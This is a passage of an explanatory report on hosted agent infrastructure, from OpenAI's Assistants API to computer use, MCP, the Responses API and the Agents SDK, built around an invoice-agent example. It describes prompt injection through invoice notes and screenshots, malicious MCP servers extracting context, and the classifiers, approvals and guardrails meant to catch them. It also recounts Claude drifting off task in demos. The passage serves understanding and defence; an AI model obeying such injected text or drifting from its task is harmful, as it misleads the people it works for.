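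OpenAI replaced Retrieval with a tool called file search in the API's second version. ClonePartner, a vendor that publishes a guide to leaving the API, dates that version to April 2024. OpenAI published the default settings for file search, which cut each document into 800-token chunks, each overlapping the next by 400 tokens. A 40,000-token contract became about 99 chunks. The tool turned each chunk into a list of 256 numbers, a sixth as many as in OpenAI's LangChain guide. For each question, it rewrote the query, split a complicated one into several, and searched by keyword as well as by meaning. It then ranked the results and passed up to twenty chunks to the model, or 16,000 tokens if all were full.

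Code Interpreter, the Python sandbox from ChatGPT, became the second hosted tool. Previously, customers who wanted an agent to run code had to provide their own sandbox or run the code without one on a machine they cared about. Now the model wrote Python, OpenAI's machines ran it, and the result went into the thread. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a maths tutor for the first twenty Fibonacci numbers "with code", and the customer receives a plain list. To see the code that produced it, the customer has to fetch the run steps.

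The wholesaler still ran its own three functions. Chase (2023), in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*, explained this division three weeks after the launch. OpenAI called the built-in tools itself, and for all others it told the customer which function to run and waited for the result. Otherwise, he wrote, the API used the same loop as ReAct and AutoGPT, in which the model alone decides the next step.

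Microsoft also offered the API on its Azure cloud, but Retrieval was not yet available there in February 2024. *Retrieval with the Azure OpenAI Assistants API* (baeke.info, 2024) showed how to give an assistant the customer's own search function, `hr_query`, instead.

### Custom GPTs

At the same conference, OpenAI launched a consumer version called GPTs, customized copies of ChatGPT that users could set up with instructions, documents and tools, largely without code. OpenAI said the Assistants API was built on the same capabilities. TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay* reported that Canva, a design company, and Zapier, which connects business software, got early access and had already released their own GPTs. Chase saw GPTs as a second attempt at an app store, after the plugins.

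In a GPT, the loop ran inside ChatGPT, including the calls to outside services, and the person using it had a ChatGPT account. If the wholesaler's clerk had set up the invoice agent as a GPT, OpenAI's servers would have sent the request to the email service, whereas with the Assistants API the wholesaler sent it.

InfoQ (2023) reported worries that OpenAI could use the planned GPT store to spot promising ideas from outsiders and build them into its own products, and that customers would find it hard to leave a proprietary platform.

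### Waiting, paying and guessing

Customers' complaints about the API mostly concerned three things, one of which was the waiting. A request to the chat API returned the model's reply, but creating a run returned only a status, and the customer's code had to keep checking whether the run had finished. OpenAI's sample code checked every half second. *Assistant API run status stucks*, another post on the forum, describes code that created the assistant, the thread, the message and the run, then checked repeatedly for the status `requires_action`. The run went straight to `completed` without calling the function. The customer took this for a fault, though a model is free to answer without a tool. OpenAI later added streaming, which sends updates as they happen.

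Cost was harder to fix. Customers paid not only for their questions but also for the history and retrieved passages that OpenAI's servers added. OpenAI later let customers cap the tokens a run could read and write. In its example, a run has a limit of 500 tokens for prompts and 1,000 for replies. If the first call to the model uses 200 prompt tokens and 300 reply tokens, 300 and 700 are left for later calls. Caps of this kind were a poor fit for file search, for which OpenAI recommended a prompt limit of at least 20,000 tokens, or ideally none. A run that reached its reply limit also stopped with the status `incomplete`, whatever it had already done, so the wholesaler might find that some buyers had received their reminders and others had not.

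The third complaint was that customers had little control over what the model read. Chase wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how it managed the chat history or performed retrieval. He distinguished between context that the model pulls by calling a tool and context that the customer's code pushes into the prompt because the programmer knows it will be needed. For example, code can list a database's tables in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to call a tool to find them. Most of the reliable agents he had seen made heavy use of pushing, while GPTs and, to an extent, the Assistants API relied more on pulling.

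OpenAI's overview includes an example of an assistant searching a file unnecessarily. The user asks a maths tutor for a two-question quiz. File search is still switched on from an earlier step, and the assistant begins its reply by saying it found no specific information in the uploaded file, though the user hadn't asked it to use the file. Some customers had the opposite problem. *Assistants API fails to use Retrieval tool as effectively as GPTs* reports that an assistant ignored its files unless the prompt told it to look, while a GPT used them without being told.

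Chase's company, LangChain, sold tools for building agents, so he had a reason to prefer customers who wrote their own loops. But his later assessment, *Why you should outsource your agentic infrastructure, but own your cognitive architecture* (July 2024), praised OpenAI's saved configurations, background runs and stored messages as work that no customer should have to repeat. It objected that a thread allowed only one run at a time, that customers could not easily edit what a thread contained, and that a list of messages was too simple a record for a complicated agent. The invoice agent, for example, has to keep track of which buyers have had a reminder this month. A programmer would put that in a table, but a thread holds it somewhere in the conversation, where OpenAI's servers may eventually cut it.

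Developers of open frameworks treated the API as one more component. LlamaIndex, an open framework for connecting models to documents, had a wrapper for it within days. Its *Benchmarking OpenAI Retrieval API (through Assistant Agent)* described a test of Retrieval against a simple home-made pipeline, using a paper about Meta's Llama 2 model as the document. LangChain released OpenGPTs, an open copy of both the API and GPTs that worked with four model providers and let customers change the retrieval method.

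### A beta until the end

OpenAI never declared the Assistants API finished. In March 2025 it released a successor, the Responses API, and said it would retire the Assistants API once the new one could do the same things. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI API*, called the Assistants API "a perpetual beta". He found it more natural to continue a conversation by passing along the last response's identifier than to think in terms of threads, messages and runs.

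Coffey and Mital (2025), of OpenAI, gave the fullest explanation in *Why we built the Responses API*. They wrote that some developers had liked the Assistants API, but that it never reached mass adoption because its design was "limiting and hard to adopt relative to Chat Completions", the stateless chat API. By late 2024, they wrote, it was obvious to OpenAI that it needed a single API to combine the two. They were promoting the replacement, so their account calls for some caution, but it agrees with Chase's and Willison's. They did not explain the beta label. Most likely, OpenAI saw little point in finalizing a design that most customers had passed over.

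OpenAI first aimed to shut down the Assistants API in the first half of 2026. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) set the date at 26 August 2026 and described assistants as an "early take" on agents from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Deprecation Notice*, a post on a Zoho help forum, reproduces the email telling customers that OpenAI would add no features or new models in the meantime. Some customers disputed OpenAI's claim that the successor now matched the old API. One had software that created assistants automatically, but their replacement, prompts, could only be created by hand in OpenAI's dashboard. Another missed the old API's setting for shortening long threads, though it was imperfect.

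OpenAI closed the API on 26 August 2026, as planned, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. In a 2025 notice quoted in *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, OpenAI had promised that the move would let customers "preserve all their data". The guide includes a script for copying a thread's messages into the new system, but the script stopped working on the day of the shutdown. Customers who had not copied their threads by then could rebuild a conversation only from messages they had stored themselves, which threads had been meant to make unnecessary. OpenAI is already deprecating prompts as well.

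### What OpenAI gained from hosting

While it was available, the Assistants API linked requests that had previously reached OpenAI separately, so an analyst no longer had to work out which ones belonged together. The run identifier covered every call to the model in the wholesaler's Monday job, and the assistant identifier connected that job to the agent's other jobs. A run is close to a session, meaning all the requests in one agent's work on one task, but the customer still decided how to divide the work. The wholesaler could put a year of reminders in one thread or split a single job among several.

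OpenAI also received material that never reached the model. The scaffolds of early 2023 had sent OpenAI only what went into a prompt. With Retrieval, customers uploaded whole files, and the model received only the best-matching passages from long ones. If the wholesaler uploaded every buyer's credit terms so that the agent could quote the right ones, OpenAI stored them all until the wholesaler deleted them.

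The third gain was that some of an agent's actions took place on OpenAI's machines. When the model called `send_email`, OpenAI still had to rely on the customer's report of what happened next. When the model called Code Interpreter, OpenAI ran the code itself. The run steps preserved the program and, according to OpenAI's *Steps*, could include its text output and images. The customer's view of this record could be incomplete, and in the Fibonacci example the list of outputs came back empty. But calculations in a sandbox are among the least worrying things an agent does, and emails, payments and database changes still happened on the customer's side.

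OpenAI learned little from the API about who was using an agent. Customers could label a thread with a user's identifier but did not have to. Anyone with a key to a project could read all its threads, so OpenAI recommended that customers keep their own list of who could see which thread. That list, which linked people to conversations, stayed in the customer's database. Even with stored records, OpenAI could miss misuse, and malware later used the API as a message channel.

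How much OpenAI learned depended on which customers moved over, and Coffey and Mital give no figures. The users who responded when OpenAI announced the shutdown included someone who implemented AI at a law office and liked being able to show colleagues the assistants in the dashboard, without any code. Another, posting in *Assistants API beta deprecation*, ran an app through which clients used their own assistants. A user of a Zoho integration had to ask what the email about the shutdown meant for them. LangChain judged the API a good fit for chatbots and simple ReAct-style agents, but reported that the agents companies put into production each had a somewhat different loop. The makers of those agents had most reason to stay with the stateless API and keep the loop on their own machines. To show how quickly customers had taken up the Responses API, OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it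 had overtaken Chat Completions in tokens, but did not mention the Assistants API's traffic.

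## Computer use and the Model Context Protocol from late 2024

So far, a programmer at the wholesaler has had to write a function for every action the invoice agent takes. If the wholesaler keeps its accounts in an old desktop program with no API, such a function may have nothing to call. A clerk can still use that program by looking at the screen and clicking, and in October 2024 Anthropic began offering a model that worked the same way. A month later it published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools.

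### How computer use works

Anthropic opened computer use to its API customers as a public beta on 22 October 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). The customer sends a task with the computer tool enabled, and the model often begins by requesting a screenshot, which the customer's code takes and sends back. The model then returns an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing some text, and the code carries it out on a computer the customer controls. The code sends a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model requests no further actions.

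If the wholesaler's agent works in an ordinary mail program, part of one reply might look like this in Anthropic's format of August 2026:

```json
[
  {"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01", "name": "left_click",
   "toolset_name": "computer", "input": {"coordinate": [640, 212]}},
  {"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_02", "name": "type",
   "toolset_name": "computer", "input": {"text": "accounts@harbourcafe.example"}},
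  {"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_03", "name": "screenshot",
   "toolset_name": "computer", "input": {}}
]
```

Anthropic's computer use capability let Claude operate a computer through actions such as clicking 640 pixels across and 212 down the screen to put the cursor in the address field. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) describes the arrangement as "You provide the computer", whereas OpenAI's Code Interpreter ran on OpenAI's machines. Anthropic did publish a sample set-up, a small Linux desktop with Firefox and an office suite, which customers could run in a sealed container.

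Anthropic trained Claude to count pixels so that it could click in the right place. According to *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic used only a few simple programs for the training, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Claude still scored far below people on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. It scored 14.9% from screenshots alone and 22.0% with more steps, while people usually score 70 to 75%. The next-best AI system scored under 8%. While Anthropic was filming its demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another demonstration, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

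OpenAI followed in March 2025 with a research preview for selected API customers, announced in *New tools for building agents* (2025). The preview's model, which also powered OpenAI's own browsing agent, Operator, scored 38.1% on OSWorld. As with Anthropic's version, the model produced mouse and keyboard actions and the customer's code turned them into commands. OpenAI has since replaced the preview with a `computer` tool that can request several actions in one reply. Anthropic's version left beta in August 2026 and can also request several actions per reply. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* cut its longest insurance-claims job from 32 minutes to 13, though this may be a best case because it appears in a launch post.

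A single reply can contain several actions, so the model can click "New message", type the address and the text, and click "Send" before the next screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* therefore advises customers who want a person to confirm important steps to check before each action.

### What a screenshot shows the model developer

With functions, the wholesaler's code determined what it passed on, but a screenshot contains whatever is on the screen, which might include the other buyers in the list, the inbox behind the open message or a colleague's chat notification. According to Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?*, the only data collected from the interface are screenshots and the user's inputs and outputs. Even with that limit, the model developer receives far more incidental material than it would from a well-written function.

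The developer also loses much of the structure that function calling had provided. The log contains `left_click` and a pair of coordinates instead of a call to `send_email` with a recipient, so anyone reading it has to look at the previous screenshot to tell whether the click was on "Send" or "Delete". Anthropic built classifiers to detect when customers were using the feature and whether harm was occurring. Because the US elections were two weeks away, it also monitored requests for election-related activity and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. Its announcements gave no accuracy figures for these measures.

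Some newer tools restore part of the structure. Anthropic's browser tool, released in August 2026, gives the model the web page's structure along with the picture, so the model can choose a field or button instead of a position. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a different method, in which the model writes short scripts to control the browser. A script that clicks a button labelled "Send" is much easier to search for than a coordinate.

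The images also have gaps. Anthropic compares the model's view to a flipbook, because the model sees a series of still images and can miss an event that happens between them. If the mail program shows "Delivery failed" for two seconds, Claude and Anthropic may both miss it. Work in the background or on another part of the desktop doesn't appear either. For most actions other than a screenshot, the customer's code only has to return a short text such as "OK".

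A screenshot of the message in the "Sent" folder is still better evidence that the message was sent than the word "sent" that the wholesaler's function used to return. It isn't proof, because the wholesaler could be running the agent on a test copy of the mail program, which would look the same.

Screens also contain text that outsiders wrote, so the buyer's malicious note on an invoice works here too. Anthropic runs classifiers that scan the screenshots for such instructions and, when they find one, prompt Claude to check whether it came from the user. Customers can ask Anthropic to turn this off, for example when no one is available to answer. OpenAI tells customers to treat only the user's own instructions as permission and to ask for confirmation immediately before the agent sends anything to a third party. It counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it. As with functions,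 the wholesaler has to build the approval step.

### Servers, clients and tools

MCP connects AI products to software that does have an API. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, each new data source previously needed its own custom connection to each AI product. Connecting ten products to twenty services could take 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, it takes thirty pieces of software, one for each product and one for each service. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic, which released it as open source in November 2024.

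An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as searching a company's files or sending an email, and an MCP client connects to it. Anthropic's announcement used "client" for the whole AI application, but programmers also call the application the host and use "client" only for the part that manages one connection.

The client opens the connection and requests the server's list of tools. The wholesaler's mail company might list `send_email`, with a name, a description and a schema for the inputs. OpenAI's function descriptions have the same three parts, so the application can pass the entry to a model as an ordinary tool. When the model writes a call, the client sends it to the server, the server runs it, and the application returns the result to the model. With MCP, though, the mail company writes the description once, and the wholesaler's programmer or any other customer of the mail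 company can use it without writing a function.

A local server runs on the same machine as the client, which starts it and exchanges text with it directly. A remote server has a web address and may belong to another company. At launch, Anthropic's desktop application for Claude supported only local servers, though Willison (2024) noted that the specification already described how to reach remote ones. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers, including ones for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database. If the wholesaler's accounts are in Postgres, the programmer can connect the agent to them through the Postgres server. Anthropic then receives only the tool descriptions, calls and results that the application forwards.

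The server's owner writes the descriptions, so the customer has to trust them. A mail company could add an input called `customer_history` to `send_email`, and a model that had just read the accounts might fill it in. OpenAI warns that a malicious server can extract anything in the model's context and that a server may change its tools unexpectedly. Anthropic addresses this with a feature, in beta since September 2026, that lets customers pin a server's list of tools so that Claude keeps receiving the version they reviewed.

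### Who calls the mail server

In 2025 OpenAI added support for remote MCP servers to the Responses API, the successor to the Assistants API, as The Decoder reported. By July 2025 Anthropic offered a similar feature, the MCP connector. With both features, the model developer's servers act as the client, so the invoice agent can now reach the same mail server in two ways.

In one set-up, the wholesaler's own program is the client. It fetches the list of tools, passes it to OpenAI, receives the model's call, sends it to the mail server and reports back. In the other, the program gives OpenAI the server's address in the request:

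```json
{
  "type": "mcp",
  "server_label": "mail",
  "server_url": "https://mail.example/mcp",
  "authorization": "ACCESS_TOKEN",
  "allowed_tools": ["send_email"],
  "require_approval": "always"
}
```

OpenAI's servers then fetch the list. When the model writes a call, the servers request approval from the wholesaler's program before sending the call on. The result goes straight into the model's context. By default, OpenAI requires approval for each call, but a customer can switch this off for some tools or for the whole server.

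| | The wholesaler's program calls the mail server | OpenAI's API calls the mail server |
|---|---|---|
| Which service sends the email | OpenAI knows only if the program mentions it | OpenAI has the server's address |
| Tool descriptions | Whatever the program passes on | The server's own list |
| Recipient and text | As the model wrote them, though the program may change them before sending | As OpenAI's servers sent them |
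| Result | Whatever the program reports | The server's reply, including any error |
| Approval | OpenAI can't tell whether anyone approved | OpenAI receives the approval, or knows that the customer turned approvals off |
| Access token for the mail account | Stays with the wholesaler | Goes to OpenAI with each request, but OpenAI doesn't store it |

With a remote server, OpenAI has both the agent's reasoning and nearly direct evidence of what the mail service did, which nobody outside the wholesaler had in 2023. OpenAI still relies on the server's report that the email went out, and it can't see inside the server, which may just forward requests to the real mail company. An approval also doesn't prove that a person reviewed the call, because a program can approve every call automatically.

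Remote servers also make it easier to recognise the same tool across customers. Two wholesalers that write their own email functions might call them `send_email` and `notify`, but two customers of the same mail company connect to the same address and get the same list of tools. A model developer could count the requests that named the mail company's server to find out how many agents could send email through it.

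With approvals off, the wholesaler can no longer hold an email back. The model can write both reminders, have OpenAI's servers send them and give its final answer within one request, so the emails have gone before the wholesaler's program receives anything back. It is then up to OpenAI to stop a bad call, and it has built safeguards to detect and block hidden instructions from servers. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* suggests leaving out tools that write data or have financial or security implications, which would rule out the tool an invoice agent needs to send reminders.

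The wholesaler's accounts would probably have stayed behind its firewall, where neither company's connector could reach them. Anthropic's connector still requires a server with a public address. OpenAI's guide, as of December 2026, describes a tunnel that lets OpenAI's servers reach a private one. If the wholesaler connects its accounting database this way, the whole job can run in a single request, instead of the six it needed in 2023. OpenAI then receives everything the database server returns, unless the wholesaler trims the results on that server.

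Customers with zero data retention can use OpenAI's MCP tool under that arrangement, though the mail company's own rules apply to any data sent to it. Anthropic's zero data retention arrangement does not cover its *MCP connector*, and Anthropic retains the tool descriptions and results under its standard policy.

### From Anthropic's project to a shared standard

Most of the ideas so far, such as the ReAct loop and the vector database, had moved from open projects into the model developers' products. MCP began with a model developer, Anthropic, which published it for anyone to implement, including competitors. OpenAI's function-calling format had also spread to open projects, but it remained part of one company's API. Publishing MCP openly was in Anthropic's interest, since every server that somebody else wrote gave Claude another tool.

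Block, a payments company, and Apollo had connected MCP to their systems by its launch, and the makers of coding tools such as Zed, Replit and Sourcegraph were working on it. OpenAI's support mattered more, because a competitor's customers could now use the same servers. A Chinese translation of its announcement, *Responses API 新增工具和功能*, adds that OpenAI joined the protocol's steering committee. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini also became a client. By the project's own count, in December 2025 it had more than 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits, though automated systems can download the same kit many times. These figures show how widely programmers had adopted MCP, but not how many calls went through a model developer's connector and how many through customers' own programs.

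On 9 December 2025, Anthropic announced in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) that it was giving MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation, which also looks after the Linux kernel. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others. Block contributed goose, its open-source agent framework, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for the instructions that software projects give coding agents. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) described the aim as a neutral home for open agent technology. MCP kept its way of making decisions and its maintainers, still led by Soria Parra, so the move changed less in practice than it might suggest.

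In 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation announced 97 new members. By December 2026 OpenAI had deprecated the Responses API's built-in connectors to Gmail, Dropbox and a few other services in favour of MCP servers. The change applies to models released after 1 September 2026. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's API supports the whole protocol, however. Anthropic's connector is still in beta and handles only tool calls, so customers who want MCP's other features, such as shared prompts and documents, have to run their own client.

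MCP does not require a commercial model. The wholesaler could replace Claude or GPT with an open-weight model on its own computers and keep the same mail and database servers. The mail company would notice no difference in the calls it received, and the model developer would not see them.

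## The Responses API and OpenAI's Agents SDK, March 2025

On 11 March 2025 OpenAI released two products for building agents. The Responses API runs on OpenAI's servers, like the chat API before it, but it also takes over part of the agent loop. The Agents SDK (software development kit) is a free code library that customers run on their own machines. They keep the loop and can run it on another company's model.

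### One request, several model turns

A request to the chat API returned one reply, and if that reply was a tool call, the customer's code had to run the tool and send another request. A request to the Responses API can cover several turns of the model. When the model calls a hosted tool, OpenAI's servers run it, add the result to the model's context and run the model again. This repeats until the model finishes its answer or calls one of the customer's own functions, which only the customer can run. The hosted tools at launch included web search and file search, a document search tool carried over from the Assistants API.

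Suppose the wholesaler wants its agent to check two more things before it chases a buyer, namely the buyer's credit terms and whether the buyer is still in business. The wholesaler has uploaded the credit terms to OpenAI as files, and the second check needs a web search. The functions for invoices, addresses and emails still run at the wholesaler. With two late buyers, a run might go like this:

| Request | What the wholesaler sends | What happens at OpenAI | What comes back |
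|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task | The model calls for the overdue invoices | One function call |
| 2 | The identifier of response 1, both invoices | The model searches the files for the credit terms, then searches the web for news of the buyers, then calls for their addresses | A record of the searches, two function calls |
| 3 | The identifier of response 2, both addresses | The model writes both emails | Two calls to `send_email` |
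| 4 | The identifier of response 3, the word "sent" twice | The model writes its final answer | A message |

The model runs six times in four requests, and three of those turns fall within the second request. The core of that request looks like this:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-4o",
  "previous_response_id": "resp_01",
  "input": [{
    "type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": "call_1",
    "output": "[{\"invoice\": 2041, \"buyer\": \"Harbour Cafe\"}, {\"invoice\": 2057, \"buyer\": \"Mill Lane Deli\"}]"
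  }],
  "tools": [
    {"type": "file_search", "vector_store_ids": ["vs_terms"]},
    {"type": "web_search_preview"}
  ]
}
```

The full request would also repeat the instructions and the wholesaler's three function descriptions, but not the conversation. OpenAI looks up the response named in `previous_response_id` and uses it to supply the history. As with Assistants API threads, the model still has to read the whole history.

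The wholesaler can end up with a less complete record of the run than OpenAI has. OpenAI's API reference lists file search results, web search results and Code Interpreter output among the extras that a customer can request. If the wholesaler doesn't request them, it learns that the model searched for Mill Lane Deli, but not necessarily what the model found. OpenAI had the results because it ran the search.

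### Storage by default

An identifier is only useful if OpenAI has kept the response it refers to. *Conversation access with previous_response_id*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the quickstart guide, according to which OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the customer sets `store` to false. During that time, the customer can read them in the dashboard. OpenAI's current page on data controls gives the same default but puts the period at ["at least 30 days"]. This documentation contradicts Willison's launch-day description of storage as an option that customers turn on by adding `"store": true` to the request.

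*Conversation access with previous_response_id* is a programmer's question about whether chatbot users could return to a conversation months later. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, so the identifier is unreliable for this. The customer has to keep its own copy or use a conversation object, which OpenAI keeps until the customer deletes it.

The same data page lists no stored conversation by default for the chat API, so a customer that moved to the Responses API and changed nothing else began to leave a copy of each response with OpenAI. This copy is separate from the abuse monitoring logs, which OpenAI keeps for up to 30 days for both APIs, even when `store` is set to false.

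Stored responses gave OpenAI little new text, but they did give it the links between responses. Response 4 in the invoice run points to response 3, which points to response 2, and so on back to the task, so an analyst can follow the whole job without comparing prompts. Some or all of these links may be missing, though, because customers can still send the full history as a list of messages or start a new chain in the middle of a job.

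### Who can read the reasoning

The Responses API returns a reasoning model's reasoning as a separate output item of type `reasoning`. An agent works better if the model can still read that item on the next turn. If the invoice agent decides in its second turn that Harbour Cafe has sixty days to pay rather than thirty, it shouldn't have to work that out again when it writes the email.

Customers can carry the reasoning forward in two ways. If they continue a stored response by its identifier, OpenAI's servers supply the earlier reasoning. If they manage the history themselves, they have to send the reasoning items back with each request, as the specification quoted in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* instructs. Customers who don't let OpenAI store their responses, including those with zero data retention, can request these items with the reasoning encrypted.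 They keep the encrypted text and return it with the next request, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it for the model.

The customer cannot read the full reasoning in either case. *openai-responses*, a third-party guide for coding assistants by jezweb, says that customers get summaries and OpenAI gets the complete reasoning. That is a weak source, but the API's design suggests the same, since OpenAI would have no reason to encrypt text that customers could read. The forum post's outline of the specification includes a field for plain-text reasoning, but labels it as belonging to GPT-OSS, the models whose weights OpenAI has published.

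Some customers also found that they couldn't retrieve the reasoning to use elsewhere. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a customer requested the encrypted reasoning and got an error message saying that OpenAI doesn't provide it for stored responses. The customer wanted to move a conversation from one project to another and to resume conversations after the 30 days were up.

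This reversed the usual position, because OpenAI could now read more of an agent's reasoning than the programmer could. In the ReAct scaffolds of 2023, both could read the model's reasoning in the text. Now, if the invoice agent writes to the wrong buyer, the model may have written down a reason, but the programmer who has to fix the agent can see at most a summary of it. OpenAI can read the original while it has the response, though the written reasoning may not be what caused the mistake. If the wholesaler has zero data retention, nobody may be able to check afterwards, because the wholesaler holds text that it can't decrypt and OpenAI has kept no copy.

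### Swarm

The Agents SDK grew out of Swarm, a small library that OpenAI published in 2024 to show how several agents could work on one task. According to its README, Swarm ran almost entirely on the customer's machine, called the chat API and stored nothing between calls. The README directed customers who wanted hosted conversations and built-in memory to the Assistants API.

Swarm's central idea was the handoff, in which one agent passes work to another. In an example reproduced by The Decoder, a triage assistant receives a question about the weather and forwards it to a weather assistant. OpenAI labelled the library experimental and educational, warned against using it in production and offered no support. But when OpenAI introduced the Agents SDK to replace Swarm, it said several customers had deployed Swarm successfully.

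OpenAI also credited three open, general-purpose Python tools with inspiring the SDK. Pydantic checks that data has the right form, Griffe extracts documentation from Python code, and MkDocs builds documentation websites. The SDK still depends on the first two. The credits did not include LangChain or AutoGPT, which had made the agent loop popular two years earlier.

### An invoice goes through a handoff

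The SDK has four main parts. An agent is a model with instructions and a set of tools. A handoff transfers control from one agent to another. Guardrails check an agent's inputs and outputs, and tracing records what happens during a run. The SDK's runner executes the agent loop, a job the programmer's own code did in 2023.

Suppose some buyers are late because they dispute the bill. The wholesaler doesn't want to send them a payment reminder, so its programmer sets up three agents:

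```python
from agents import Agent, Runner

reminders = Agent(
    name="Reminders",
    instructions="Write a polite reminder for the overdue invoice.",
    tools=[find_address, send_email],
)

disputes = Agent(
    name="Disputes",
    instructions="Summarise the buyer's complaint for a clerk.",
    tools=[open_ticket],
)

triage = Agent(
    name="Triage",
    instructions="Look up the invoice and pass it to the right agent.",
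    tools=[find_invoice],
    handoffs=[reminders, disputes],
)

Runner.run_sync(triage, "Deal with invoice 2057.")
```

The four tools are ordinary Python functions that the programmer wrote elsewhere in the program and marked as tools. The SDK generates from each one the description that function calling requires.

The run begins when the SDK sends the model the triage agent's instructions, the task, and descriptions of `find_invoice` and a transfer tool for each of the other two agents. The model calls `find_invoice`, and the wholesaler's code returns the invoice with a note from Mill Lane Deli that half the crates arrived broken. On its second turn, the model calls the transfer tool for disputes. The only effect is that the SDK replaces the triage agent's instructions and tools with those of the disputes agent and calls the model again with the conversation so far. The model then calls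 `open_ticket`, and a clerk takes over.

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, described a handoff as one agent treating another almost like a tool. OpenAI's servers receive it as an actual tool call, with a name like `transfer_to_disputes`, followed by a request with new instructions. The three agents may all use the same model.

This division is safer because the disputes agent has no function for sending email, so a hostile note can't make it send one. But the triage agent reads the same note to decide where the invoice goes, so a buyer can avoid reminders just by complaining.

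Guardrails are meant to catch some of this. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* demonstrates one with a homework tutor. The guardrail first checks that a question is about homework, and a triage agent then chooses between a maths tutor and a history tutor. A guardrail can use a model to make its check, which led Willison to write that parts of the design looked like "trying to solve AI security problems with more AI". A check on the agent's final answer can stop a rude message to the clerk, but it runs after any email has been sent. The wholesaler would do better to check the recipient inside `send_email`, in code that doesn't depend on a model.

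### Where the traces go

The SDK runs on the customer's machine, but by default it sends OpenAI a trace of each run. According to the SDK's documentation page *Tracing*, a trace records the model's replies, tool calls, handoffs, guardrails and any events the customer adds. The customer can go through the run step by step in a dashboard on OpenAI's platform.

For the disputed invoice, the trace would show that the triage agent handled two turns and passed the work to the disputes agent, which opened the ticket. OpenAI also receives much of this in the requests themselves, but the trace labels each step with the agent that took it and groups the steps into one run. It can also include steps that didn't involve a model, such as a guardrail written in ordinary code.

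A customer can switch tracing off for a whole machine with an environment variable, for a whole program with `set_tracing_disabled(True)`, or for a single run. Tracing isn't available to customers with zero data retention. At launch, the SDK worked with any provider whose API followed the chat format, and OpenAI now claims on the package page that it supports more than a hundred other models. OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK* explains that tracing uses the customer's OpenAI key unless the customer sets a different one for it. A program that runs another company's model but still has an OpenAI key therefore sends its traces to OpenAI unless somebody turns tracing off.

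| Model the SDK calls | Tracing | What OpenAI receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | On | Each request, and a trace of the whole run |
| OpenAI's | Off | Each request |
| Another company's | On, with an OpenAI key | Only the trace |
| Another company's | Off | Nothing |

In the third case, OpenAI may learn more about an agent built on a competitor's model than it learned about AutoGPT, which ran on OpenAI's own. But the customer's program produces the trace as a debugging aid, and one line of code turns it off. Honest customers will often leave tracing on because it is useful, but someone who builds an agent to send fraudulent invoices has good reason to turn it off. OpenAI can't require tracing, because the SDK's MIT licence lets anyone change the code. OpenAI does control the official version, where only its own collaborators can propose code changes and outsiders can only report bugs and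 request features.

### AgentKit and the hosted harness

OpenAI then turned to people who didn't want to write the code either. Its *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), published on 6 October, announced Agent Builder, a visual editor in which customers design a workflow by connecting boxes on a canvas. The kit also included ChatKit, for putting a chat window into the customer's own product, and a registry where administrators manage an organisation's data connections. Ramp, a finance company, reported that it had built an agent for buyers in a few hours. InfoQ (2025) described the kit as the infrastructure that most organisations end up writing themselves, and pointed out that teams that wanted portability could still use the SDK to run agents on their own systems.

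In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder, its visual editor, on 30 November 2026, less than fourteen months after the launch. In its list of deprecations, OpenAI directs customers to the Agents SDK or to Workspace Agents in ChatGPT. ChatKit remains available. The SDK is an awkward replacement because it requires customers to write code, which Agent Builder was supposed to spare them.

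OpenAI continued to offer hosting, however. On 10 September 2026 it opened a public beta of the Agents API, which runs the whole loop on OpenAI's servers. The API uses the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A harness is a scaffold complete enough to run an agent by itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), customers choose whether the agent's commands run in a sandbox at OpenAI, at a partner company or on their own machines, while OpenAI manages the context, the tools and any helper agents.

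The Agents API has sessions built into its design, so OpenAI no longer has to infer them. An example in OpenAI's *Tracing* shows the record of one turn, in which a main agent and two helpers produced eleven model replies and ten tool calls and used 252,468 tokens in 97 seconds. The record lists each call under the agent that made it. Tracing is on by default, as it is in the SDK. Unlike the SDK, the Agents API runs the loop itself at OpenAI, so a customer who turned tracing off would lose the display, but the work would still run there. OpenAI's data page also lists the Agents API as ineligible for zero data retention.

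### Did the in-house kits take over?

By 2025 the model developers had their own versions of most of what the open projects had introduced. Google had its Agent Development Kit, and Anthropic would later release a kit built from its own coding agent. BestHub's *How to Think About Agent Frameworks* discusses Google's kit alongside OpenAI's SDK, CrewAI, LlamaIndex, Agno and AutoGen. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the in-house kits displaced the open frameworks.

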